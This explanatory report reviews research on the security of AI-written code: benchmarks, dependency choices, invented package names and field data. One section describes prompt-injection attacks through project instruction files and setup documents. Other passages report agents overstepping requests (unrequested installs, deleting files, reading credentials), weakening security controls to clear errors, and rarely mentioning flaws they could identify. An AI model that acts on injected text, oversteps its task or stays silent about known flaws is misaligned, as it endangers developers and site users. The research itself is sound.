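Deng and colleagues tested whether such mistakes were accidents by recreating the situation just before 70 of them and giving an agent the same task again, three times for each setup. When the original mistake was weakening a security control to get rid of an error, a mid-range model repeated it in 13 of 27 runs, and in 7 of 27 when the prompt asked for production-ready code. The rates would be lower in ordinary work, because an agent had already failed at these tasks, but the mistakes were clearly not one-offs.

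The same omission can affect many sites. CVE-2025-48757 concerns Lovable, a service that generates whole applications from written descriptions. The databases behind its sites did not adequately restrict which records each visitor could read, so strangers could read other people's data.

The study has no comparison group of human-written applications, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. Small sites by inexperienced programmers may have just as many unlocked pages.

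### Packages from other people

A dependency adds to the attack surface if its code handles a stranger's data, as the photo site's image decoder does. It also lets the package's publisher send new code to every program that installs or updates it. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) cites earlier research on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, which found that, on average, using one package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

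Andročec also ran the closest thing to a controlled test of what agents add. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each built 100 web applications from written specifications, once with a paragraph of security requirements in the prompt and once without it. The applications listed about three direct dependencies on average without the paragraph and more than six with it. With the paragraph, security warnings fell by about a third overall. Serious warnings about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but those about packages rose from 198 to 344.

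The paragraph called for measures such as hashed passwords and secure session cookies, and the agents installed packages to provide them. In the JavaScript applications, each dependency had about 0.37 serious warnings on average with or without the paragraph, so the total rose because there were more dependencies. The newly added packages brought 220 serious warnings, all traced to three packages, and the flaws were in tools that compile those packages during installation. A visitor to the finished website is unlikely to reach these tools, so the rise in warnings probably overstates the rise in what a stranger can attack. Twelve applications that used only equivalent packages without the compiling step had no serious package warnings. Human programmers who had to hash passwords would probably install a package too, but the experiment didn't include any.

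For a comparison with people, *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests from popular GitHub projects. The last two rows of the table show the paper's counts per pull request.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Choices of a version with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
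| Fixes of a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Vulnerable choices per 100 pull requests | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| Fixes per 100 pull requests | 2.5 | 29.8 |

When adding or updating a package, agents were 1.5 times as likely as people to choose a version with a publicly known vulnerability. A patched version already existed in 87% of those cases. Agents also seem to have chosen older versions, since 37% of their vulnerable choices needed a major upgrade to fix, compared with 13% of people's. Major upgrades can break a program.

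But agents brought in fewer vulnerable versions per pull request, because they added or updated about one package each time and people about six. Singla and colleagues emphasize that, overall, agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. Most of that gap comes from how many vulnerabilities people fixed, and automation tools may have made some of those fixes. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) found that such tools, which mostly keep packages up to date, had opened about a third of the apparently human pull requests in its data. If Singla and colleagues' human sample also includes them, it overstates how diligently people update packages. People and agents may also have worked on different tasks.

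Twist and Zhang (2025) analyzed the same collection of pull requests in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* and found far fewer additions. Only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests added a new dependency, for a total of 2,128 new dependencies, whereas Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000 additions by agents. Singla and colleagues covered seven package systems and Twist and Zhang covered only four languages, but that can hardly explain an elevenfold difference. The two teams probably counted different things as additions. Twist and Zhang may also have missed some additions, since they found new packages in only 9 of 7,480 JavaScript and TypeScript pull requests, although programmers in those languages rely on many small packages.

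Agents most often added packages for testing and development, which shouldn't run on a live website. Neither team determined whether the new packages were necessary.

### Packages that do not exist

Language models sometimes suggest a package that does not exist. Attempts to install it usually fail. But an attacker who has noticed the name can register a malicious package under it, an attack called slopsquatting. The next developer or agent to follow the model's suggestion will then install the attacker's code.

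Spracklen and colleagues made the first large-scale measurement of invented packages, using 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open models were to packages that didn't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.0%, including that of the one open model, from DeepSeek. Commercial models had therefore improved only a little, and at least one open model had caught up with them.

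Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the answers contained at least one invented name. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. If the models suggest those 25 names as often as the others, about one answer in 2,700 to 4,200 would include one of them. Perhaps few of these registrations were malicious, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. Churilov found evidence of malware in one. But attackers can choose names that models suggest often, and all five models had 104 invented names in common. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malware.

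The test used single answers, not agents that can look up a package before installing it. An agent that gets an error for a missing package can look for the right one. But if an attacker has registered the missing package's name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error.

### Cloud, container and build settings

Many teams describe their servers, networks and access rights in text files that cloud services use to set them up. A few lines can let a program read every file in an account. Barrak and colleagues studied 349,156 pull requests that changed such text files. Pull requests that openly came from agents created new infrastructure 34.0% of the time, compared with 21.4% for people's pull requests. The agents' pull requests were also about four times as large.

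New infrastructure creates more opportunities for mistakes, but a new database on a private network doesn't give outsiders a new way in. People may also prefer to have agents set up new systems, in which case the difference reflects the tasks agents are given rather than how they do them.

Overly broad permissions can come from the same shortcut as the special login address. When a cloud service refuses a request, the developer or agent can clear the error by finding and granting the one missing permission or by granting all of them. Deng and colleagues traced 100 of the 1,186 flaws in their live applications to repairs that restored a feature by weakening a security control, such as relaxing the rule on which other websites may send requests.

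Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested seven models on 17 Amazon cloud tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks. With detailed security instructions, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4's valid configurations passed one scanner, but only 23.1% passed a second. The researchers had set the first scanner to ignore minor problems. The second failed a configuration for a single breach of its policies, which covered encryption and logging as well as access. A missing log may be poor practice but doesn't let anybody in, so the share of configurations with an unnecessary opening could be far below the 77% that failed the second scanner.

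Whether a setting exposes a program also depends on where the program runs. Andročec discarded warnings that applications accepted connections on every network interface, because the applications were running inside containers (sealed-off environments), where that is normal. On a server connected directly to the internet, the same setting could open the program to everyone.

### Applications that would not otherwise be online

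A new application adds its own attack surface, even if its author limits permissions carefully. The 200 applications that Deng and colleagues audited came from a collection of 9,041 open-source projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. About 96% of the projects in the collection were web applications, and 984 of those (11%) were live. The median project had 8,254 lines of code and took just over eight days from first commit to last.

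Lovable reported in early 2026 that its users were creating more than 100,000 applications a day. Even if only one in a hundred went online, that would be 1,000 new sites a day from one service. The true share could be lower than the 11% in the collection, because the researchers left out projects that were very small or had little documentation, and these are less likely to be live. It could also be higher, because they missed sites that were not linked from their projects. The researchers did not ask the owners what they would have done without AI, so the study cannot show how many of these sites would have existed anyway.

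Inexperienced owners can also expose data without adding a web address. One agent-built application saved copies of its database as files, and the owner published them in a public repository with the rest of the code. Anyone could then read users' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. Keeping such files out of the repository is routine for a professional, but the agent had left it to the user. Deng and colleagues attribute 72 of the flaws to missed steps of this kind.

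### The coding tool as a way in

A coding agent is itself a program that takes in outside text, such as a project's documentation, a stranger's bug report, a web page, or an instruction file that came with downloaded code. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) point out in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that an agent on a developer's laptop has the same access as the developer, including to stored passwords and keys. In Manadhata and Wing's terms, this makes the agent an entry point with high privileges. It is unusually risky because a language model cannot reliably separate its user's instructions from instructions that somebody has hidden in the text it reads.

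*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes tests of 314 hostile instructions placed in files that assistants read for guidance on a project. Several types of attack had high success rates, and the results were consistent across programming languages, tools and models. Choosing the right product is therefore unlikely to be enough of a defence.

Setup documents can have a similar effect. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested agents on 12 scenarios in which an attacker had changed only a project's setup instructions. The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings of package names, but nearly all missed instructions to fetch packages from an untrusted source. The same model could catch an attack in one coding tool and miss it in another. A fixed check of each package's name, source and version before installation caught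 most of the attacks the agents missed.

Connecting an agent to other services enlarges this surface further. An agent connected to a bug tracker reads more text from strangers, and an attacker has more to gain from manipulating an agent that can access a cloud account. If an agent automatically reviews pull requests on a build server, anyone who can submit a pull request can send the agent text, and the server may hold the keys for publishing a release.

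Developers seem willing to delegate such work. In a survey in *Cuckoo Attack* (2025), 80% of respondents had let an agent set up a development environment from a project's documentation or were willing to. The figure was 74% for changes to build settings and 73% for changes to editor settings. Most of the tools studied showed only the title and shortened address of a web page the agent had read, so users would have had trouble spotting hostile text.

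This exposure affects the developer's computer or build server, not the photo site, and it ends when the agent stops running. But an attacker who gets in this way can add code that stays in the site. Vyskočil and colleagues recommend running agents in a container, away from personal files and other projects. They think relying on people to approve every command is unrealistic, because most people eventually tell the tool to allow everything.

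### Additions nobody asked for

Andročec's experiment again provides the best evidence of unrequested additions in new applications. Twenty of the specifications for JavaScript applications mentioned no users, accounts or sessions. Yet 17 of the 38 comparable applications built from them without the security paragraph listed a package for logins or sessions, compared with 36 of the 38 built with it.

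The higher figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the paragraph also required protection against forged requests, which programmers often build with sessions even on a site without accounts. The 17 are harder to explain, because nothing in those prompts called for such a package. However, a listed package does not prove that a site has a working login page, and Andročec did not count login pages.

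Developers also complain about unrequested work in practice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 10.2% of these, or about one episode in every 12 or 13 sessions, the agent had gone beyond the request, for example by adding infrastructure during a narrow task or by changing code in response to a question. Both the overall rate of problems and the share involving overreach fell between February 2025 and April 2026.

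These figures include only what developers noticed and mentioned. A developer is likely to object when an agent rewrites a page that was fine, but could easily miss an extra web address that causes no errors. The figures may therefore leave out much of the unrequested exposure that matters for security.

Controlled tests suggest that agents often do more than they were asked to on some tasks. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents working on system tasks changed their environment without permission, such as by installing dependencies, in up to 53% of runs, and created unrequested test or draft files in up to 79%. Both figures are the worst results, not averages. Most leftover files would be harmless if they never reached a live server.

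*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 harmless tasks that gave them a chance to go beyond the request, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the tool and model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one tool and 27.7% in another. On one set of paired tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but did in 17.1% of runs without that statement.

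The tasks were meant to tempt the agents, so the results don't show how often agents overstep in everyday work. Qu and colleagues also measured actions such as deleting files and reading credentials, not additions to a program. Clear limits might stop an agent from leaving a test address on the photo site too, but the agent could treat that address as part of its permitted task.

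## How often does AI write vulnerable code in controlled tests?

Current AI models still fail about a quarter to more than half of the tasks in security tests, depending on the model and the test. These tests use tasks in which a security mistake is easy to make, so the rates don't apply to code in general. Most of the tests also don't include human programmers, so they can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more often than people do.

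### From Copilot to the current models

The best-known early figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), in which about 40% of the programs completed by Copilot, a code completion tool, were vulnerable. The researchers wrote 89 short, unfinished programs and had Copilot fill in the missing code, with up to 25 suggestions for each, which produced 1,689 complete programs. Most of the unfinished programs targeted flaws on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous types. One was a login page that stopped where the program had to look up the username in a database. If Copilot's code pasted the username straight into the database command, the researchers counted it as an SQL injection vulnerability.

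The researchers used static analysis where they could and read the code where they couldn't. They checked each program only for the flaw they had designed it around, so they would have missed any others. They did not check whether the code worked or whether an attacker could exploit it. Two years later, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated the Python part of the experiment with newer versions of Copilot, and the share of vulnerable programs fell from about 37% to 27%.

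The longest-running series of tests since then comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model receives a comment describing a function and has to complete the function, which it can do safely or unsafely. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. The prompts do not mention security, and Veracode grades the results with its own static-analysis tool.

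The four flaws are SQL injection, weak cryptography (such as an outdated method of encryption), cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a page displays a stranger's text in a way that lets it run as code. On the photo site, someone could hide a program in a caption, and it would run in the browser of everyone who viewed the photo. In log injection, a site writes a stranger's text unfiltered into its own records. A visitor could type a username containing a line break and a false entry, which the developer might later read as genuine.

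The table shows the share of tasks that models completed without the flaw. The July figures are from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The October figures are from Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026), which analyzes Veracode's latest results. The last row is the plain average of the four rows above it.

| | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
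|---|---|---|---|
| Overall figure given by Veracode | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average of the four flaws | 49% | 49% | 50.4% |

The best score in Veracode's tests has barely changed in a year. GPT-5 Mini scored 72% in October 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first with 73% in October 2026, a difference of less than one task out of 80. In its October 2026 press release, Veracode called 73% a record and gave the previous high as GPT-5.5's 68% from July, not GPT-5 Mini's 72%.

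The rise in the overall figure is also hard to interpret, because it went up by 6 points between July and October while the average for the four types of flaw went up by about 1. The two should be equal, since each type has the same number of tasks, but the overall figure was 6 or 7 points higher in the first two rounds and almost 12 points higher in October. Vonk noticed the October discrepancy but found no explanation. The breakdown by flaw might cover a different set of models from the overall figure.

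Veracode also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise could come from adding stronger models. Comparing successive models from one company avoids this problem. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in July. Opus 5.5 scored 11 points higher in October. If the October round used the same 80 tasks, Opus 5.5 completed about nine more of them safely, which is better evidence of progress than the change in the average.

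SQL injection is one of the flaws that models avoid best, even though their training data will include thousands of database commands built unsafely by pasting text together. Veracode uses these commands as its example when it suggests that models write unsafe code because they were trained on old, unsafe code. A better explanation is that the safe way to write a database query is a standard pattern that a model can apply without any information about the rest of the program, whereas preventing log injection depends on where a piece of text came from and whether other code has already cleaned it.

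That also makes log injection hard to judge from a single function. If the photo site's login form rejects any username with a line break, a later function can safely write the username to the log, but a scanner that checks only the later function may flag it. Some of the 87% of log-injection tasks that models fail could therefore be harmless in a complete program. Veracode also has a commercial interest. In its October post, it concludes that a mid-priced model combined with its scanner beats the best model without a scanner. The company chose flaws that its product can find, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

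### Attacking the finished program

Other researchers run the AI-written program and attack it. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has 392 tasks in which a model writes the whole server side of a web application. The tasks combine 28 application descriptions with 14 frameworks (toolkits for building applications). The researchers checked whether each application worked, then tried to break into it with prepared attacks. Across 11 models, they could exploit about half of the working programs.

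AutoBaxBench extends the approach. Some of its attacks, such as SQL injection, use only the application's web addresses. Others inspect the data the application stores, looking for problems such as plain-text passwords. Exploit tests miss any flaw that nobody prepared an attack for, so scores on such benchmarks are likely to make programs look safer than they are. Static-analysis tools, by contrast, can make programs look either safer or less safe than they are.

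Even so, models usually do worse on broader benchmarks than on Veracode's short functions. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study in which Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Google Gemini models on 200 tasks from two established security benchmarks. Checkmarx, another company that sells security tools, paid for the study. The models produced working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task tested for, so more than half of the working answers contained it.

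Kabanov's study and Veracode's July round both tested GPT-5.5. The model wrote safe code for 68% of Veracode's tasks and at most 36% of Kabanov's, in results published the same month. How often a model writes vulnerable code can only be stated for a particular set of tasks.

Task size explains part of these differences. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of avoiding each possible mistake, independently of the others. It will write a function with one possible mistake safely 90% of the time, but an application with four possible mistakes safely only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Many benchmarks also count a program that doesn't work as a failure, which lowers the score without adding any vulnerability.

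Real projects are harder still, because new code has to fit the existing code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 requests for new features in open-source projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions to 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were secure. That model is now several generations old. Judging by Kabanov's figures, newer models would probably produce more working solutions, but it is less clear how much better they would do on security.

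### Tasks that invite mistakes

Pearce and colleagues deliberately wrote programs in which a simple, working completion could be vulnerable. This is a sensible way to study mistakes, since testing functions that add two numbers would reveal no security flaws. The 40% is therefore a rate for risky tasks, which most code does not involve.

Converting a benchmark's failure rate into a vulnerability density requires knowing how often risky situations arise in real work. Suppose the 10,000-line photo site has 500 functions, and the easiest way to write 20 of them is unsafe. A model that gets 40% of those 20 wrong leaves eight flawed functions, which is 1.6% of the total, or 0.8 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. If only five functions are risky, the same model leaves two flaws, or 0.2 per thousand lines. The same test result could therefore mean more flaws or fewer than the invented density of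 0.5 per thousand lines used earlier for the site.

These rates are a better guide to exposed code than to something like a change in a page's colors. The mistakes are possible only in functions that handle data from strangers, and an attacker can reach many of those functions. If a developer asks an agent for a new search box, login page and upload form, all three are risky, so a failure rate of 27% or 40% may be fairly accurate.

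The prompts also differ from ordinary work in that they usually don't mention security. The tests therefore show what developers get when they don't ask for secure code, which is useful because many don't ask. When Andročec had agents build web applications, adding a paragraph of security requirements roughly halved the serious warnings about the applications' own code.

### Worse than whom?

Pearce and colleagues' experiment included no programmers, so it doesn't show whether Copilot's 40% was better or worse than human performance. That rate would be an improvement if programmers made the same mistakes in 50% of the scenarios, but four times as bad if they made them in 10%. Veracode's tests also lack a human comparison. Veracode acknowledged in its 2025 report that tracing data through a program is difficult "even for humans", and the human pass rate on the log-injection tasks would be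 particularly interesting.

Some benchmarks seem to include a human baseline, because they consist of tasks on which people have failed. Zhao and colleagues chose feature requests for which human programmers had written vulnerable code, so even 10.5% secure solutions is an improvement on the humans' zero for those tasks. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan used the same idea earlier, in *Is GitHub's Copilot as bad as humans at introducing vulnerabilities in code?* They put Copilot in situations where a developer had introduced a vulnerability, and it reproduced the vulnerable code about 33% of the time and the later fix about 25% of the time. They concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers.

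The figures don't support that conclusion, because of how the tasks were chosen. Suppose a human and an AI model each have a 20% chance of making a mistake on any of 100 tasks, independently of each other. The human gets about 20 tasks wrong. If researchers then give the model only those 20, it will get about four wrong, so it appears five times as reliable although the two are equally good. For a fair comparison, researchers have to choose the tasks before they know who failed, and give them to both.

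A few experiments have compared programmers who had an AI assistant with programmers who didn't. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, such as encrypting a message. Overall, the people who could use the assistant, an early OpenAI model, wrote significantly less secure code. They were also more likely to believe that their code was secure. Assistant users who trusted it less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

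Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues got a different result in *Lost at C* (2023). Fifty-eight students wrote a shopping-list program in C, a language that makes it easy to mishandle the computer's memory. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one, and the researchers concluded that the effect on security was small.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the conflict between the results. Encrypting a message safely requires knowing which methods are sound. An unsound method also produces a scrambled message, so a user who accepts the assistant's suggestion gets no warning. Memory mistakes in a shopping list are more likely to crash the program or lose an item, and a student who sees that happen can fix the code, whoever wrote it. If this is right, an assistant does the most harm to security when insecure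 code works as well as secure code, as it does in a web page with no access check.

A third experiment, *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), fits neither pattern neatly. Its 25 participants solved programming problems with and without Copilot. They wrote more secure solutions to the harder problem when they had Copilot, but having it made no difference on the easier one. An assistant may help people with problems that are beyond them but mislead them on problems where they would otherwise have looked up the right answer.

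All three studies are small. To have an 80% chance of telling a 40% flaw rate from a 30% one, researchers need about 350 independent attempts in each group. With a few dozen people, they can reliably detect only large effects, and two sound studies can easily disagree. The studies also tested assistants that suggested short pieces of code for a person to read and accept. A current agent writes far better code, but the person using it may read almost none of it, so the old results are a poor guide to the current risk, which could be higher or lower. Comparisons of AI-written and human-written code in public repositories avoid artificial tasks, but researchers can't control which tasks go to AI and which go to people.

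### Flaws that spread from nearby code

The human baseline matters less when studying what makes the same agent write better or worse code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the surrounding code. For instance, if the photo site's upload form fails to check file names properly, an agent building a new form for videos might copy the mistake.

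In the first of two experiments, Sun and colleagues used 96 tasks adapted from AutoBaxBench, made up of 24 web applications in each of four frameworks. Each task required an agent to build a new application in a project that already contained up to five others. The new application did not depend on these neighbors, and the prompt did not mention them. The researchers prepared working safe and flawed versions of each neighbor, and also ran every task with no neighbors. Each agent attempted each task three times. An attempt succeeded if the application passed every functional test and withstood every attack.

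The success rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average with flawed neighbors than with no neighbors. It fell by 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5, about 3.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.5 for GLM 5.3. With safe neighbors, it was 4.4 points higher on average than with no neighbors, and the gains ranged from 1.4 points for GLM 5.3 to 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average gap between safe and flawed neighbors was therefore 7.8 points.

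With 288 attempts per agent in each condition, a fall of two to four points for any one agent could be due to chance, but all three agents fell beside flawed neighbors and rose beside safe ones. When the prompt told agents to follow the existing style, the effects in both directions grew as the number of neighbors increased from one to five. Neighbors whose only flaws could not occur in the new application made little consistent difference. Agents therefore seem to copy particular mistakes from the code around them, rather than writing less secure code in general.

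The effect was much larger in real projects. For the second experiment, Sun and colleagues took known vulnerabilities in five widely used C and C++ projects, each with an attack that triggered the flaw and crashed the program. They removed the code at the site of the flaw and asked an agent to rewrite it from a short description that did not mention security. Each task had two versions, one in which they had edited similar code elsewhere in the project to be safe and one in which they had made it unsafe. In one case, a neighboring file checked the length of some data before using it in the safe version, but not in the unsafe one. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file and copied the check in the safe version, but left it out in the unsafe one.

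There were 20 such pairs of tasks, and five agents attempted each task five times. An attempt succeeded if the project still compiled and the known attack no longer worked. The success rate was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was unsafe, with gaps from 25 to 49 points depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with its success rate falling from 91% to 42% because of code it had not been asked to change.

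Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger here because an agent has to study the surrounding code to complete a missing piece of a real project, whereas it could ignore the neighboring web applications. The choice of tasks may also have contributed. From 1,507 recorded vulnerabilities, the researchers kept only those that were fixed within a single function and had similar code elsewhere, then reviewed about 50 by hand and chose 20. This selection made copying especially likely. The effect can reach the 35.4 points measured here, but it will be weaker in a project with nothing similar to copy.

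The C and C++ tasks also had no neutral version, because an agent can't complete a missing function without the surrounding program. So it is unclear how much of the gap comes from unsafe code doing harm and how much from safe code helping. In the web applications, the two effects were about equal.

The instructions in the prompt changed the size of the gap but never closed it. The table gives the results for the C and C++ tasks.

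| Instruction added to the prompt | Gap in success rate between safe and unsafe surroundings, across five agents | Gap for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points | 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points | 55 points |
| Be careful not to copy bugs, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points | 32 points with the security reminder |

Asking an agent to match the existing style, which many teams would consider good practice, doubled GLM 5.3's loss in the web applications when the neighboring code was flawed, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. The warning about copying bugs brought Opus 5 back to the level it reached with no neighboring code, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also reduced the benefit of safe neighboring code, so the agents appear to have relied less on existing code overall instead of picking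 out the bad parts.

A general reminder to follow good security practice worked better as a first step, because it raised the success rate even when there was nothing to copy. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt at the C and C++ tasks in safe surroundings. In unsafe surroundings, its success rate rose from 42% to 68%, but it still failed almost a third of the time on tasks that it could evidently do.

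Coding agents can often identify the flaws in their own code, so lack of knowledge does not explain these failures well. Sun and colleagues took the vulnerable C and C++ code from three agents and asked each agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 75.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, at 64.2%. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar, equally vulnerable code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, but this one is consistent with the experiment, in which changing the nearby code changed the result.

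The agents rarely mentioned the flaws unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in its final message in 11.8% of the vulnerable cases and Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did. A developer who asked about bugs would have learned of most of these flaws. However, the researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so the 69.9% figure does not measure how often the same question would produce false alarms about sound code.

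Sun and colleagues worry that each copied flaw could become a model for the next. Their experiments cover only one step of that process and don't follow a project through many changes. But even one step makes old flaws more harmful. Suppose the photo site has one unsafe upload function and the developer asks an agent for five similar ones. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates for C and C++, counting every failure as a flaw, about three of the five would be flawed on average if the developer left the old function alone, and fewer than one if the developer fixed it first.

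## Is AI-written code less secure than human code in real projects?

Evidence from real projects is mixed. In public pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, agents' code contained suspect security patterns less often than people's code did. In coding sessions from 2026, code that agents wrote almost alone had nearly four times as many security warnings per line as code that people wrote themselves. Both findings are based on warnings rather than proven vulnerabilities.

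In real projects, people choose which tasks to give an AI agent, read some of the code it writes and may discard it. A difference in security between AI-written and human code may therefore come from the tasks or the review rather than from who wrote it.

### Pull requests from five agents

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five AI agents with 4,027 from people, all in public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. A program searched the added lines for text associated with eight types of flaw, such as a password written into the code or a database command assembled from pieces of text. The search covered 8,933 pull requests with code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, just under a quarter of the total.

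At least one suspect pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. The gap came mainly from passwords and other credentials in the code (0.9% against 2.2%) and from commands that run text as code (0.2% against 0.8%). No type of flaw was clearly more common in the agents' code. Codex wrote 59% of the agents' pull requests in the search, so the 2.9% reflects Codex more than agents in general.

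Like other static-analysis warnings, these matches can be false alarms. One early pattern matched ordinary import lines, which inflated its count about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. The search also misses flaws that consist of absent code, such as a page with no access check. Deng and colleagues often found flaws of this kind in live applications. The search would miss packaging mistakes too. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes a leak involving Claude Code in which all the application code was sound but the packaging settings were wrong.

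The agents differed more from one another than agents as a whole differed from people:

| Author | Median lines changed | Merged | Reverted within 90 days of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 54% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 76 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 59% | 10.5% |
| People | 52 | 76% | 11.5% |

Suspect patterns appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, about twice the human rate, and in only 1.6% of Cursor's. The 9.5% represents only 23 pull requests, however. Claude Code's pull requests were also about eight times as large as most of the others, so they had far more lines in which a pattern could appear. Among the pull requests for which Kraishan had the code, maintainers had merged nearly all of those from people, Codex, Devin and Cursor, but only about 60% of those from Claude Code and Copilot. Some of Claude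 Code's suspect patterns may therefore be in code that no project accepted.

Kraishan tried to allow for size by comparing patterns per 100 added lines, and found only negligible differences between people and each agent. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The test takes the chance that a random pull request from an agent has a higher density than a random one from a person, and subtracts the chance that it has a lower one. More than 90% of the pull requests had no pattern, so most pairs tie at zero, and the result is almost the same as the difference between the shares with any pattern. For Claude Code the test gives 0.05, and the shares differ by 4.9 percentage points (9.5% for Claude Code and 4.6% for people). This doesn't show whether Claude Code wrote riskier lines or just more of them. Sorting the pull requests by size is more informative. Agents had fewer patterns than people among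 the largest pull requests, and there was no difference in the four smaller size groups.

Codex's low revert rate is the most striking result, but it is weak evidence about security, since developers don't revert flaws they haven't noticed. Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if a commit with a revert-like message touched its most-changed file in the next 90 days. In a busy file, such a commit might undo somebody else's work, which could be why the human rate is as high as 11.5%. The projects also differed, with the human pull requests coming from 810 projects and the agents' from about 2,800. At least 58% of the agents' pull requests in the revert comparison came from projects with no human pull requests to compare them with.

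Studies disagree on whether AI-written code needs more later changes of other kinds. Kraishan found that no agent's code needed more follow-up commits per changed line than human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared likely AI-written code with matched human code and found that commits involving AI were smaller but needed more modification afterwards.

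The biggest limitation is that these pull requests date from July 2025 or earlier, so they provide no direct evidence about the agents developers use now.

### Coding sessions from 2026

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has the best field data on newer agents. It covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had installed a tool that records which lines an agent wrote. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The researchers ran Semgrep, a static-analysis program, on each project before and after every commit and counted the security warnings that appeared and disappeared. The last column of the table gives the difference between the two counts.

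| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings removed per 1,000 added lines | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 25% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| People and an agent | 34% | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| An agent (at least 99% of lines) | 41% | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| All commits | 100% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

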